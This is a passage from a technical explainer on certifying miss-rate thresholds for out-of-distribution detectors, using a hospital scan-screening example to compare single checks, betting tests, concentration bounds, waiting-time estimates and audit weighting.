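Yamada and colleagues varied the target in ASAT, their successor algorithm, which also retrains the detector's scoring function as labels arrive. They again used simulated bell-curve scores with 20% of inputs shifted, and averaged the results over five runs of 100,000 inputs. The table shows their waiting times, converted into shifted inputs, alongside the exact single check at a 5% failure probability.

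| Target miss rate | Inputs before first certified threshold | Shifted inputs among them | Exact single check | Normal inputs flagged at the end | Lowest possible at that target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 209 | 42 | 14 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 672 | 134 | 29 | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 507 | 59 | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 66,004 | 13,201 | 299 | 50.4% | 28.9% |

Lowering the target miss rate α from 5% to 1% multiplied the number of shifted inputs needed by 26, whereas the exact single check needs only five times as many. The requirement grows roughly with 1/α², as it does with Hoeffding's inequality. After 100,000 inputs, the system's true miss rate was 0.2%, well within the 1% target, but it achieved this only by flagging half of all normal inputs.

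These results also come from a tuned margin. Yamada and colleagues raised its leading constant from 0.5 to 0.65 to allow for the changing scoring functions, and they say the experiments test a practical variant, not the version they proved safe. With 1,000 thresholds and a 20% failure probability, certifying a first threshold at the 5% target under the proved margin would take about 29,500 shifted inputs, even before any retraining.

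### Betting against a bad miss rate

The gambler's game can also serve as the test itself. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe the idea as betting repeatedly against a hypothesis: if the bets make a lot of money, the hypothesis is probably false. Here the hypothesis is that the miss rate at some threshold is α or more. The hospital starts with £1 of imaginary money, and each labelled shifted scan multiplies it by

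1 + b × (α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the scan would have passed as normal and 0 otherwise. The hospital chooses the bet b, between 0 and 1/(1 − α), before it sees the scan. If the miss rate really is α or more, the game is fair or worse, so by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The hospital certifies the threshold when it does.

With the largest bet, each catch multiplies the money by 1/(1 − α), or 1.053. After k catches in a row the hospital has 1/(1 − α)^k, which reaches 1/δ when (1 − α)^k falls to δ. The single check has the same condition, so the required count is also the same. The money is £19.59 after 58 scans and passes 1/δ at the 59th, when it reaches £20.62. The hospital can therefore check after every scan and still certify the detector after 59 catches in a row.

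The drawback is that a single miss loses all the money. Starting again with a new £1 would mean repeating the test until it passes, which the method was supposed to avoid. A smaller bet leaves some money after a miss. If the hospital expects a miss rate of about 2%, it can set b to 0.63, so that a catch multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95 and a miss by 0.02/0.05. The previous section used the same factors to compare a 2% miss rate with 5%, so the money measures the evidence so far for 2% over 5%.

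| Misses so far | Shifted scans for a single check planned around that number | Shifted scans for the betting test, checked every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 97 |
| 1 | 93 | 127 |
| 2 | 124 | 158 |
| 4 | 181 | 219 |
| 6 | 234 | 280 |

Checking after every scan requires 34 to 46 extra shifted scans in this table, but the hospital doesn't have to guess the number of misses in advance. If the detector's true miss rate is 2%, the betting test is certain to certify it eventually, after about 250 shifted scans on average. The single check with 234 scans fails such a detector about one time in five.

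The hospital can also split its £1, putting half on the largest bet and half on the smaller one. It then needs 68 scans if there are no misses and 150 if there is one. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bet as data arrive, which gave much narrower intervals in their simulations than Hoeffding-type bounds did. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting.

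Every choice of bet needs at least 59 scans. The same minimum applies to the tool in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which stops AI agents whose attempts at a task look likely to fail. The tool sets no threshold while (1 − α)^n is greater than δ, where n is the number of successful past attempts available for calibration. It handles repeated checking differently, by setting the threshold from the highest value that each of those attempts reached at any step. The hospital cannot use this method because it has one endless stream of scans rather than hundreds of short ones.

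### Whether trying many thresholds needs a correction

The factor L in ψ accounts for the chance that a bad threshold among the 1,000 looks good by luck. But the thresholds are not independent: raising the threshold never increases the miss rate or its estimate, because every scan that scores above a high threshold also scores above a lower one.

A threshold is bad if its true miss rate is above α. If the algorithm adopts a bad threshold, it adopts either the highest bad threshold on the grid or a lower one. The estimated miss rate at a lower threshold is at least as high, so if a lower one passes the test, the highest bad one passes too. An error is therefore possible only if the bound fails at the highest bad threshold. The hospital doesn't know which threshold that is, but it was fixed before any data arrived, so a bound for a single threshold is enough.

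*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) uses the same kind of monotone error to calibrate on a single batch of data with one upper bound. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, extended the approach to continuous checking with betting tests, and their proof applies Ville's inequality only at the best threshold. Hultberg and colleagues use the same step. The argument also works for the algorithm of Vishwakarma and colleagues, because weighting audited inputs more heavily doesn't change the order of the estimates. Their claim about getting close to the best threshold needs only one more fixed threshold, the one whose miss rate is below the target by the chosen tolerance. Yamada and colleagues would still need to correct for the number of scoring functions, because retraining can reorder the scans.

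Dropping L cuts the hospital's requirement from 19,140 shifted scans to 10,710. Most of the excess remains, so it must have another cause. The table compares methods at a 5% target and a 5% failure probability, assuming that no scan scores above the threshold the hospital certifies.

| Method | Valid when checked after every scan | Shifted scans before first certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single check | no | 59 |
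| Betting with the largest bet | yes | 59 |
| Margin of Hultberg and colleagues | yes | 138 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | no | 600 |
| ψ, one threshold | yes | 10,710 |
| ψ, 1,000 thresholds | yes | 19,140 |

Hultberg and colleagues have a formula much like ψ, with a double logarithm and a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. It reaches 5% after 138 shifted scans mainly because it includes the variance of a miss, α(1 − α), which is 0.0475 at the target. The bound behind ψ allows each scan to move the total by up to 1 in either direction, like a £1 bet on a coin toss, which has a variance of 1. A miss indicator spans only half that range, and this difference alone makes the count required by ψ four times too large. The rest of the excess arises because ψ does not account for how rare misses are and has loose constants. Balsubramani notes that a modified proof brings the leading constant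 close to its optimum for large samples.

Using the variance also makes the number of inputs needed rise less steeply as the target gets stricter. For a 1% target, the margin of Hultberg and colleagues needs 718 shifted scans, about five times as many as for 5%. The steep rise in the ASAT experiments therefore comes from the margin used there rather than from continuous checking.

Their result assumes independent, fully labelled data. This assumption holds during the cold start, when people read every scan, but not afterwards. Xu and colleagues show how to continue the betting test when people label only some inputs, as long as every input has a known, non-zero chance of getting a label.

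Even after the first certificate, continuous checking requires a stricter threshold than a single check, so the hospital flags more normal scans. With 1,000 shifted scans, an exact single check allows a threshold that misses 38 of them. The margin of Hultberg and colleagues allows 25 misses, and ψ, still at 21 percentage points, allows no certificate. In the bell-curve example with shifted scores centred on 2, the hospital would typically flag 48% of normal scans with the 25-miss threshold, compared with 41% after the single check. If it decides in advance not to certify anything before the 1,000th shifted scan, it saves the failure probability that early checks would have used up. The margin then allows 31 misses and the hospital flags about 44% of normal scans, but people would have to read every scan for nearly three years first.

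## From a required count to a waiting time

Once the hospital knows it needs k labelled shifted scans, it has to wait for them to arrive. If shifted scans don't come in bursts, we can treat each scan as having probability γ of being shifted, independently of the others. The wait is then the number of scans up to and including the kth shifted one. During the cold start people read every scan, so each shifted scan counts toward k on the day it arrives.

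### The exact wait

The mean wait, k/γ, is 59 days for the 59 scans of the simplest check. The wait exceeds n inputs exactly when the first n contain fewer than k shifted ones:

P(wait > n) = Σ (n choose j) γ^j (1 − γ)^(n−j), for j from 0 to k − 1

This wait follows a negative binomial distribution. Its standard deviation is √(k(1 − γ))/γ, which for the hospital is about 7,700 inputs, or nearly eight days. The hospital has a 48% chance of still being short of its 59 scans after 59 days, and a 5% chance after 72 days. It has about a 5% chance of collecting them all within 47 days.

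Luck affects the waiting time less when the required count k is larger, because the standard deviation of the wait is roughly 1/√k of its mean. That is 13% for 59 scans, 5% for the 354 needed in the simulations of Vishwakarma and colleagues, and under 1% for the 17,450 that their proved margin requires at the same settings.

The risk that the wait overruns is separate from the risk that a certificate is wrong. If shifted scans arrive slowly, the certificate comes late but is no less reliable. In the formulas below, δ is the accepted chance of an overrun, again 5%. The hospital could choose a higher δ for planning without weakening its certificate.

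### How Hoeffding's inequality turns days into years

The 2024 paper by Vishwakarma and colleagues gives a number of inputs that is enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to contain k shifted ones. This is their Lemma 6:

T = 2k/γ + ln(1/δ)/γ²

For the hospital's 59 scans, the first term is 118,000 inputs and the second is 2,995,732. The total of about 3.1 million would take 8.5 years to arrive, although the hospital has a 95% chance of collecting the 59 scans within 72 days.

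The proof starts from the number of shifted inputs among the first t, which is γt on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number is no lower than

γt − √(t ln(1/δ)/2)

Setting this equal to k gives a quadratic equation in √t. With c = √(ln(1/δ)/2), its positive solution is

√t = (c + √(c² + 4kγ)) / (2γ)

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so √t ≤ c/γ + √(k/γ). Squaring both sides and using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives t ≤ 2c²/γ² + 2k/γ, which is Lemma 6.

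The simplifications roughly double the answer. Solving the quadratic exactly still gives 1.6 million inputs, so most of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality. As with rare misses, the inequality doesn't account for how little a count of rare arrivals varies. After 59,000 inputs, the expected number of shifted scans is 59, with a standard deviation of about 8, but Hoeffding's lower bound is 297 below the expected number, at −238. The bound stays below zero until about 1.5 million inputs have arrived, when the hospital should expect to have seen 1,500 shifted scans.

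### A bound without the square

The multiplicative Chernoff bound takes rarity into account. If the expected number of shifted inputs is μ = γt, the chance of getting (1 − ε)μ or fewer is at most exp(−ε²μ/2). Choosing ε so that (1 − ε)μ = k, and requiring the chance to be at most δ, gives

(μ − k)² ≥ 2Aμ, where A = ln(1/δ)

This is a quadratic in μ. Its larger root, divided by γ, is a sufficient number of inputs:

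T = (k + A + √(A² + 2kA)) / γ

For the hospital, A is about 3.0 and T is about 81,000 inputs, or 81 days. The share γ now appears only once, as a divisor.

The square root is never more than k + A, so T is at most 2k/γ + 2 ln(1/δ)/γ. This bound is Lemma 6 with 1/γ² replaced by 2/γ, which is smaller whenever fewer than half of all inputs are shifted. It could replace Lemma 6 in the main theorem of Vishwakarma and colleagues with no other change to the proof. Their theorem assigns a quarter of the total failure probability to this step, so with the hospital's total of 5%, its second term is ln(80)/γ², or 4.4 million inputs. The replacement term is 8,800 inputs, which reduces this part of the wait from 12 years to nine days.

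Several other inequalities do nearly as well. For 59 scans at a share of 0.1%, the KL form of the Chernoff bound gives about 79,800 inputs. Bernstein's inequality, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents as an improvement on Hoeffding's because it uses the variance, gives about 82,200. Even the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which uses only the mean and the variance, gives 92,500. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) uses Bernstein's inequality similarly, to bound how many draws will yield k samples of an uncommon kind. The bound is k divided by their rate, plus an allowance for bad luck.

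The table shows how many inputs are enough for 59 shifted ones, with 95% confidence in the last three columns.

| Shifted share | Mean wait | Exact wait | Chernoff bound | Lemma 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,900 | 7,210 | 8,100 | 41,800 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 72,200 | 81,000 | 3.1 million |
| 0.01% | 590,000 | 722,000 | 810,000 | 301 million |

Making shifted inputs ten times rarer multiplies the exact wait by ten. The wait given by Lemma 6 rises by a factor of 75 in the first such step and 97 in the second, so its squared dependence on rarity comes from the method of proof rather than the problem. For a single shifted input, the chance of seeing none in t inputs is (1 − γ)^t, where γ is the share of inputs that are shifted. At a share of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% after 2,995 inputs, whereas Lemma 6 gives a wait of 2,997,732.

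### Days for the hospital

At 1,000 scans a day and a share of 0.1%, the main counts from the previous sections translate as follows.

| Shifted scans required | Source of the count | Mean wait | Exact 95% wait | Chernoff bound | Lemma 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | single check, no misses | 59 days | 72 days | 81 days | 8.5 years |
| 234 | single check, up to six misses | 234 days | 260 days | 275 days | 9.5 years |
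| 354 | tuned margin, in simulation | 354 days | 385 days | 403 days | 10.1 years |
| 17,450 | proved margin | 47.8 years | 48.4 years | 48.7 years | 103.8 years |

In the first three rows, nearly all of the wait given by Lemma 6 comes from the lemma itself, because its 1/γ² term outweighs its other term until k reaches about 1,500. For 17,450 scans, the wait would be decades by any method, and the lemma's factor of 2 roughly doubles it. A hospital that replaced Lemma 6 but kept the proved margin would therefore gain little in practice. The choice of arrival bound makes much difference to its plans only after it has reduced the count with an exact check or a betting test.

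### What the simulations measured

Vishwakarma and colleagues varied the share of shifted inputs in their simulations and recorded when their algorithm first certified a threshold, averaging over ten runs. Yamada and colleagues did the same for ASAT, averaging over five. Multiplying each waiting time, counted in inputs, by the share gives approximately how many shifted inputs had arrived by then.

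| Shifted share | Inputs, Vishwakarma and colleagues | Shifted among them | Inputs, Yamada and colleagues | Shifted among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | not tested | |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 10,084 | 504 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 5,028 | 503 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 2,534 | 507 |
| 40% | not tested | | 1,309 | 524 |

The required count is almost constant within each set of simulations, so the wait is very close to k/γ. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe the time as inversely proportional to the share. That matches these results better than it matches their theorem, which includes a 1/γ² term. The experiments could hardly have revealed that term, because at the 20% failure probability they used, it comes to 75 inputs when a fifth of the stream is shifted and 4,800 when the share is 2.5%.

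The spread between runs also fits the coin-tossing model. With a count of 354, the negative binomial distribution predicts standard deviations of 743, 367, 178 and 84 inputs as the share rises from 2.5% to 20%. The measured values were 602, 301, 200 and 72, about as close as we could expect from ten runs. This tests the arithmetic more than how well the model fits real deployments, because the simulated inputs were independent by design.

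The smallest share of shifted inputs in either set of simulations is 25 times the hospital's. If the required counts stay the same, the hospital would wait 354 days for a first threshold with Vishwakarma and colleagues' tuned margin and about 505 days with Yamada and colleagues' tuned margin. At the hospital's share, a simulation of 100,000 inputs, the length Yamada and colleagues used, would contain only about 100 shifted inputs and would end long before the first certificate.

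### Getting close to the best threshold

The time to come close to the best threshold did not follow the same rule. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured how long the true miss rate took to come within a chosen tolerance of the 5% target and stay there. For a tolerance of one percentage point, the time fell only 2.3-fold as the share rose eightfold, with a large spread between runs. For two points, it fell 7.8-fold, nearly in inverse proportion to the share.

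| Shifted share | Inputs to get within 1 point (± standard deviation) | Shifted among them | Inputs to get within 2 points (± standard deviation) | Shifted among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 93,011 ± 27,387 | 2,325 | 70,559 ± 35,056 | 1,764 |
| 5% | 53,971 ± 20,816 | 2,699 | 39,864 ± 22,328 | 1,993 |
| 10% | 50,748 ± 33,947 | 5,075 | 26,435 ± 14,361 | 2,644 |
| 20% | 40,240 ± 37,751 | 8,048 | 9,004 ± 3,383 | 1,801 |

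The results for intermediate tolerances do not follow a simple pattern either. The waiting time fell 2.5-fold for a tolerance of 1.5 points and 5.8-fold for 2.5 points.

The size of the safety margin suggests that chance, rather than rare shifted inputs being more informative, explains why 2,325 of them were enough in the one-point column when the comparison case took 8,048. With 2,325 labelled shifted inputs, the tuned margin is still at least two percentage points, so the algorithm adopts a threshold only if its estimated miss rate is 3% or lower. For that threshold to be within one point of the target, its true miss rate must be at least 4%. The estimate must therefore have been too low by at least one point, which can happen by chance but can't be relied on.

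The margin shrinks to one point only after about 9,500 shifted inputs have arrived, and audits after the cold start raise that number. If 2.5% of inputs are shifted, collecting 9,500 would take 380,000 inputs, while Vishwakarma and colleagues describe drawing 100,000 for their synthetic data. The runs with low shares of shifted inputs probably ended too early to show thresholds drifting out of the one-point band again. The margin shrinks to two points after only about 2,260 shifted inputs, which is close to what the simulations measured at every share.

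The hospital would need just over six years to see 2,260 shifted scans and 26 years to see 9,500. The system would save some work long before then. Yamada and colleagues found that after 100,000 inputs, it flagged 14.3% of normal inputs when 5% of all inputs were shifted, and 12.1% when 40% were. Eight times as many shifted inputs reduced the false alarm rate by only about two percentage points.

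### Why the share need not be known in advance

The hospital can't compute k/γ before launch because it doesn't know γ. It doesn't need to if it stops after a set number of shifted scans rather than on a set date.

J. B. S. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, explained the problem with fixing the sample size in advance. If someone counts 1,000 blood cells and finds that 20% are of a certain type, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes require. If the type makes up 1%, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the result is hard to distinguish from an estimate of 2%. Getting a standard error of 10% of the share requires finding about 100 cells of the rare type, but without a rough idea of the share, nobody can say how many cells to count in total. Haldane's solution, now known as inverse sampling, is to keep counting until a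 fixed number of the rare type have been found.

A certificate fits this scheme well because 59 shifted scans provide the same evidence whether they arrive over a month or five years. Yamada and colleagues note that ASAT neither uses nor requires the share.

If the hospital instead scheduled its check for the 59,000th input, there would be a 48% chance that it had too few shifted scans by then. Scheduling the check for the 72,200th input would reduce that chance to 5%, but the hospital would collect 72 shifted scans on average, 13 more than it needed.

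Stopping at a required number of shifted scans is also compatible with a single check. Staff may look at the count every day without using up the failure probability, because the count carries no information about misses. They must not let the scores influence when they stop.

### Forecasting the wait

Managers will still want a date. Each shifted scan that arrives helps to estimate the share, and with it the remaining wait. If the kth shifted input is the nth input overall, Haldane's estimate of the share is

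(k − 1)/(n − 1)

The estimate k/n is too high on average because counting always stops on a shifted input. The bias is severe when k is small. If the hospital stopped at its first shifted scan, 1/n would average about 0.7%, seven times the true share.

Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, cites a guarantee that the mean squared error of Haldane's estimate, divided by the square of the true share, stays below 1/(k − 2) however small the share is. The typical error is therefore about 13% of the share with 59 shifted scans and up to 50% with six. The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) recommends the method for rarely caught fish. If the 20th fish of a rare species is the 10,000th fish caught, the estimated share is 0.19%, with a standard error of about 24%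 of that figure.

Confidence intervals for the share are naturally expressed as ratios, and *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reviews intervals found by dividing and multiplying the share by fixed factors. If 59 of n inputs are shifted scans, a 90% interval for the share runs from about 47/n to 72/n.

A forecast has to allow for both error in the estimated share and randomness in future arrivals. Suppose it took n inputs for r shifted ones to arrive, and the hospital needs s more. For rare inputs, the ratio of the future wait to the past one hardly depends on γ, because a lower share lengthens both waits in the same proportion. The ratio follows s/r times an F distribution with 2s and 2r degrees of freedom. The hospital can therefore use standard statistical tables to find a limit for the remaining wait, assuming nothing about the share except that it stays constant.

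The table applies this to a hospital that needs 59 shifted scans and has so far seen exactly one a day.

| Shifted scans so far | Still needed | Median further wait | 95% limit, share estimated | 95% limit, share known to be 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 63 days | 208 days | 69 days |
| 10 | 49 | 50 days | 93 days | 61 days |
| 30 | 29 | 29 days | 45 days | 38 days |

After three scans, the hospital can say little more than that it will probably finish within seven months. By the tenth scan, most of the forecast uncertainty that came from not knowing the share is gone, so it makes sense to wait until then before promising a date.

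If no shifted scan has arrived yet, the data give no upper limit on the wait. After 1,000 scans without one, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of scans are shifted, so the mean wait for 59 shifted scans is at least about 20 days. The same data are consistent with a share of one in a million, which would make the wait far longer.

Using a best guess for the share before launch underestimates the wait. Suppose the hospital thinks 0.05% and 0.15% are equally likely. The mean wait would be 118 days at 0.05% and 39 days at 0.15%, which averages to 79 days, whereas using the average share of 0.1% gives 59. The 95% limit is about 138 days, nearly twice the 72 calculated from the average share, because almost all of the long waits come from the lower share.

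## Finding and labelling the shifted inputs

A shifted scan counts toward the required number only if someone recognises it as shifted. During the cold start, people read every scan. Afterwards, they read only the scans the detector flags and a random share p of those it passes. Vishwakarma et al. and Yamada et al. both set p, the audit probability, to 20% in their main experiments.

In the bell-curve example with shifted scores centred on 2, a threshold of 3.64 misses 5% of shifted scans and flags 36% of normal ones. People would read about 360 flagged scans a day and audit about 128 of the 640 that pass. The detector would let a shifted scan through every 20 days on average, and the audits would catch one in five of those, or one every 100 days.

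### Why flagged scans are not enough

If people read only flagged scans, they never see a miss, so the recorded miss rate falls over time even if the true rate doesn't. Suppose the hospital read everything until 1,000 shifted scans had arrived, then chose a threshold at which the detector would have missed 50 of them. Of the next 1,000 shifted scans, the detector flags 950, and people label only those. The records now contain 50 misses among 1,950 shifted scans, or 2.6%, so it seems safe to lower the threshold. Ignoring the safety margin, the hospital could lower it until the true miss rate was 7.4% before the recorded rate reached 5%. More misses would then go unread, so the next adjustment would make the error worse.

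Partial verification bias arises in medical studies when people with abnormal test results are more likely to have their diagnosis checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among people with biopsies, imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied people are typical of their groups, about 67 people with abnormal images and 50 with normal images have cancer, so imaging detected only 57%. This corrected estimate depends heavily on the five cancers found among the 40 biopsied people with normal images. The exact 95% interval for that proportion is 4% to 27%, which puts the share of cancers detected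 anywhere between 38% and 80%.

Better analysis of the flagged scans cannot avoid the problem. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that labels from inside the selected set cannot support any useful limit on what the selection missed. Showing that fewer than m relevant items remain among N₀ rejected ones requires labelling on the order of N₀/m rejected items. The hospital's detector passes about 233,000 scans a year, and 18 misses among them would put it at its 5% target. An audit would have to cover about 15% of the passed scans, or about 36,000 a year, to have at most a 5% chance of overlooking all 18.

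### Counting each audited miss five times

With p = 0.2, each miss that an audit finds represents five misses, so it gets a weight of 1/p = 5. Suppose the detector flags 950 of 1,000 shifted scans and passes 50. Audits find ten of those 50 on average. Without weights, ten misses among 960 labelled scans give a miss rate of about 1%. With weights, the estimate is 50 misses among 1,000 scans, which matches the true rate of 5%. A scan's weight depends on the threshold in force when it arrived, so scans from the cold start keep a weight of 1.

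*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a cervical-screening study in India, used the same kind of weighting to make 670 women with biopsy results represent a group of 2,331. Some women had refused a biopsy, so the weighting is valid only if those women resembled women with the same test results who had accepted. The hospital does not need this assumption if it picks scans to audit at random and people read every scan picked.

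Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, describe an earlier weighting method that had little bias but larger standard errors than other corrections. For the hospital, the audits might find seven of the 50 misses or 13, which would make the weighted count 35 or 65. If m is the true miss rate at the threshold in use, auditing multiplies the variance of the estimate by about

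m + (1 − m)/p

which is 4.8 for a 5% miss rate and a 20% audit. So 1,000 shifted scans under audit are worth about 208 from the cold start. The noise also comes in jumps. If the hospital has 354 shifted scans on record, a single audited miss raises the estimated miss rate by about 1.4 percentage points.

### The variance factor

The margin ψ allows for this noise through the factor c. If β is the share of labelled shifted inputs that came from audits, then

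c = 1 − β + β/p²

An ordinary label can move the running total by at most 1, and an audited one by at most 1/p. The factor c is the average of the squares of these limits. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, N labelled inputs count as only N/c in ψ. During the cold start, β is zero and c is 1. In the example, β is 10/960 and c is 1.25, so the 960 labelled scans count as 768.

This penalty is much smaller than the 4.8 above because ψ already treats every label as about 20 times as variable as it is. A method that uses the true variance would have to allow for the full increase. The proof also has a gap, because the theorem requires limits that are fixed in advance, but c uses the smaller limit for scans that happened not to be audited. In this example the margin is wider than necessary, since it allows for a variance of 1,200 in the weighted total and the true variance is about 230.

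The exact single check also works with audits. If the detector misses 5% of shifted scans, it flags 95 of every 100, audits find one of the five it missed, and the other four go unseen. One in 96 labelled shifted scans is therefore a miss. The chance of seeing no misses in k labelled shifted scans is (95/96)^k, so it takes 287 of them to bring that chance to 5% or below, compared with 59 when people read every scan.

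| Audit probability | Misses found out of 50 | c | Cold-start scans that 1,000 shifted scans are worth | Clean run needed to certify the threshold in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.05 | 52 | 1,140 |
| 10% | 5 | 1.52 | 105 | 571 |
| 20% | 10 | 1.25 | 208 | 287 |
| 40% | 20 | 1.11 | 412 | 144 |
| 100% | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 59 |

The last column applies to a hospital that has to certify its threshold from new evidence alone. If the shifted scans haven't changed, the hospital can still use its cold-start labels.

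### Two versions of the estimate

The 2024 algorithm divides the weighted misses by N, the number of shifted inputs, but Vishwakarma and colleagues define N inconsistently. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased requires N to include every shifted input, but the hospital doesn't know about the 40 that passed without an audit. If N counts only the labelled inputs, the estimate is 50/960, or 5.2%. ASAT instead divides by the total weight, 950 + 10 × 5 = 1,000, and gets 5%.

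The difference hardly matters, because at a 5% miss rate the 2024 estimate is too high by at most about a twentieth of its value, however rare the audits are. An estimate that is too high delays a certificate and doesn't cause one to be granted wrongly. ASAT's ratio can be slightly biased in small samples, but its proof requires only that each input's weighted deviation from the true miss rate averages zero.

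The variance factor in ASAT also looks different. It is 1 + (1 − p)β/p², where N and β use the total weight, and it gives the same 1,200 for the example. The 1,000 shifted scans count as 833 instead of 768 only because ASAT divides by the larger N.

### What the labels cost

In the cold start, finding each shifted scan takes about 1,000 labels, because people must also read the 999 normal scans that arrive with it. The minimum of 59 shifted scans takes about 59,000 labels. The 354 that Vishwakarma and colleagues needed in simulation would take 354,000, and the 17,450 under their proved margin would take more than 17 million. If people at a hospital already read every scan, the only new work is recording whether each scan is of an unfamiliar kind, but the hospital loses the reading time that the model would have saved.

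After the first certificate, the hospital in the example reads 489 scans a day instead of 1,000. Audits account for 128 of them and find only one miss every 100 days, so finding each miss takes about 12,800 audit labels.

Yamada and colleagues also varied the audit probability in their simulated streams of 100,000 inputs. A fifth of the inputs were shifted, and the target was 5%.

| Audit probability | Human labels in total | True miss rate at the end | Normal inputs flagged at the end |
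|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,235 | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 39,257 | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 46,229 | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 59,535 | 4.3% | 12.5% |

The cold start lasted 2,534 inputs in every case, because audits begin only when it ends. Auditing eight times as often took 64% more labels and barely changed the error rates.

A 5% audit may not be enough for the hospital. The simulated streams contained about 20,000 shifted inputs, so the detector missed hundreds, and even the lightest audit would have found dozens of those. In 100,000 of the hospital's scans, only about 100 are shifted and the detector misses five, so a 5% audit has a 77% chance of finding none of the five. The shifted inputs in the simulations also never changed, so the labels from the cold start stayed valid. Operators rely on audits most when the shifted inputs do change, which the simulations did not test.

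### Auditing where misses are likely

The hospital could audit scans that barely passed at a higher rate than the others, as long as it weights each audited scan according to its own audit probability.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied this method for social media platforms, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under EU law. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate how many it had missed, they sorted the remaining comments into bins by the score of a second, much better model, and labelled a random sample from each bin. This stratified sampling needed as few as half the labels that simple random sampling did. A poor second model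 would make the estimate less precise but not biased, because people still assign every label and each bin is weighted by its size.

The usual rule for dividing labels between bins is Neyman allocation, which *AB/BA analysis* (2022) applies to voice assistants. If bin j holds a share w of the items and a share q of those are errors, its share of the labels should be proportional to

w × √(q(1 − q))

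In that paper's example, one bin holds 10% of the recordings and has a 20% error rate, and the other has a 5% error rate. The smaller bin should get 17% of the labels, but this reduces the variance by only about 8%. The reduction is larger when the score almost determines the label. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a search for paragraphs about wages. Most of the relevant paragraphs scored above 0.9, and paragraphs that scored below 0.6 were very rarely relevant. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range reduced the spread of the estimated catch rate from 0.034 to 0.014.

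The hospital is in a worse position because its misses are, by definition, scans that the score failed to separate from normal ones. In the bell-curve example, even the ideal audit probabilities based on the score would save only 22% of the audit labels. A second model might do better. But if it can identify shifted scans among those that passed, it would be more useful in the detector, unless it is too slow to run before each result is due.

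Wei and colleagues also found that adding bins does not help when the target is rare, because each bin has too few labels to measure the variation within it. Violations made up 4.1% of the comments their filter let through, but only about one in 12,800 of the scans the hospital's detector passes is shifted.

For the betting test, Xu and colleagues proved that the best probability of labelling an input is roughly proportional to how uncertain its outcome is. In their experiments, which labelled about 30% of inputs, this approach found better thresholds than labelling the same number uniformly at random. They also set a minimum labelling probability, because a miss among rarely labelled inputs gets a very large weight. If the hospital audited its highest-scoring scans at 2%, a single miss there would count as 50.

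### Shifted scans collected in advance

The hospital might try to shorten the cold start with unusual scans from another hospital, or with normal scans altered by software. Suppose it adds 50 of these to its own first nine shifted scans, finds no misses and treats the result as a clean run of 59. A detector that catches all 50 added scans but misses 20% of the hospital's own shifted scans has a 13% chance of passing this test. At a 10% miss rate, the chance is 39%. The hospital's own nine scans put an upper limit of 28% on the miss rate, and the added scans don't lower it.

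Artificially altered scans have a similar weakness. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* offers stress-test certificates against "declared perturbation mechanisms", but these certificates do not cover undeclared changes.

Borrowed scans are still useful for decisions that cannot invalidate a certificate, such as which detector to use or how much to stake in the betting test. A poor choice makes the wait longer but leaves the failure probability at 5%.

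The hospital's own archive would be better still, if it holds an unselected run of past scans that were not used in training. People would still have to read about 59,000 scans to find 59 shifted ones, but they would not have to wait for new patients. The certificate would then depend on next year's unusual scans resembling last year's.

### Retraining the detector

Labelled shifted scans can also improve the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) used small photographs for training and texture images as shifted inputs. With 95% of normal images passing, the detector missed 22.2% of shifted inputs when trained with 100 labels and 3.6% with 2,000. Yamada and colleagues found that when they started from a weak score, retraining let over 40% more normal images pass while the miss rate stayed below 5%.

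But a retrained detector gives the same scan a different score, so the old threshold no longer applies. The hospital can't set the new threshold with the shifted scans it used for training, so it has to find and label a new set.

Yamada and colleagues proved their guarantee for a variant of ASAT that they call calibration-safe. This variant keeps using the old scoring function with its certified threshold while it tests the new function in the background, using only inputs that arrived after the new function was trained. It switches over once the new function has a qualifying threshold of its own, so people never have to go back to reading every input.

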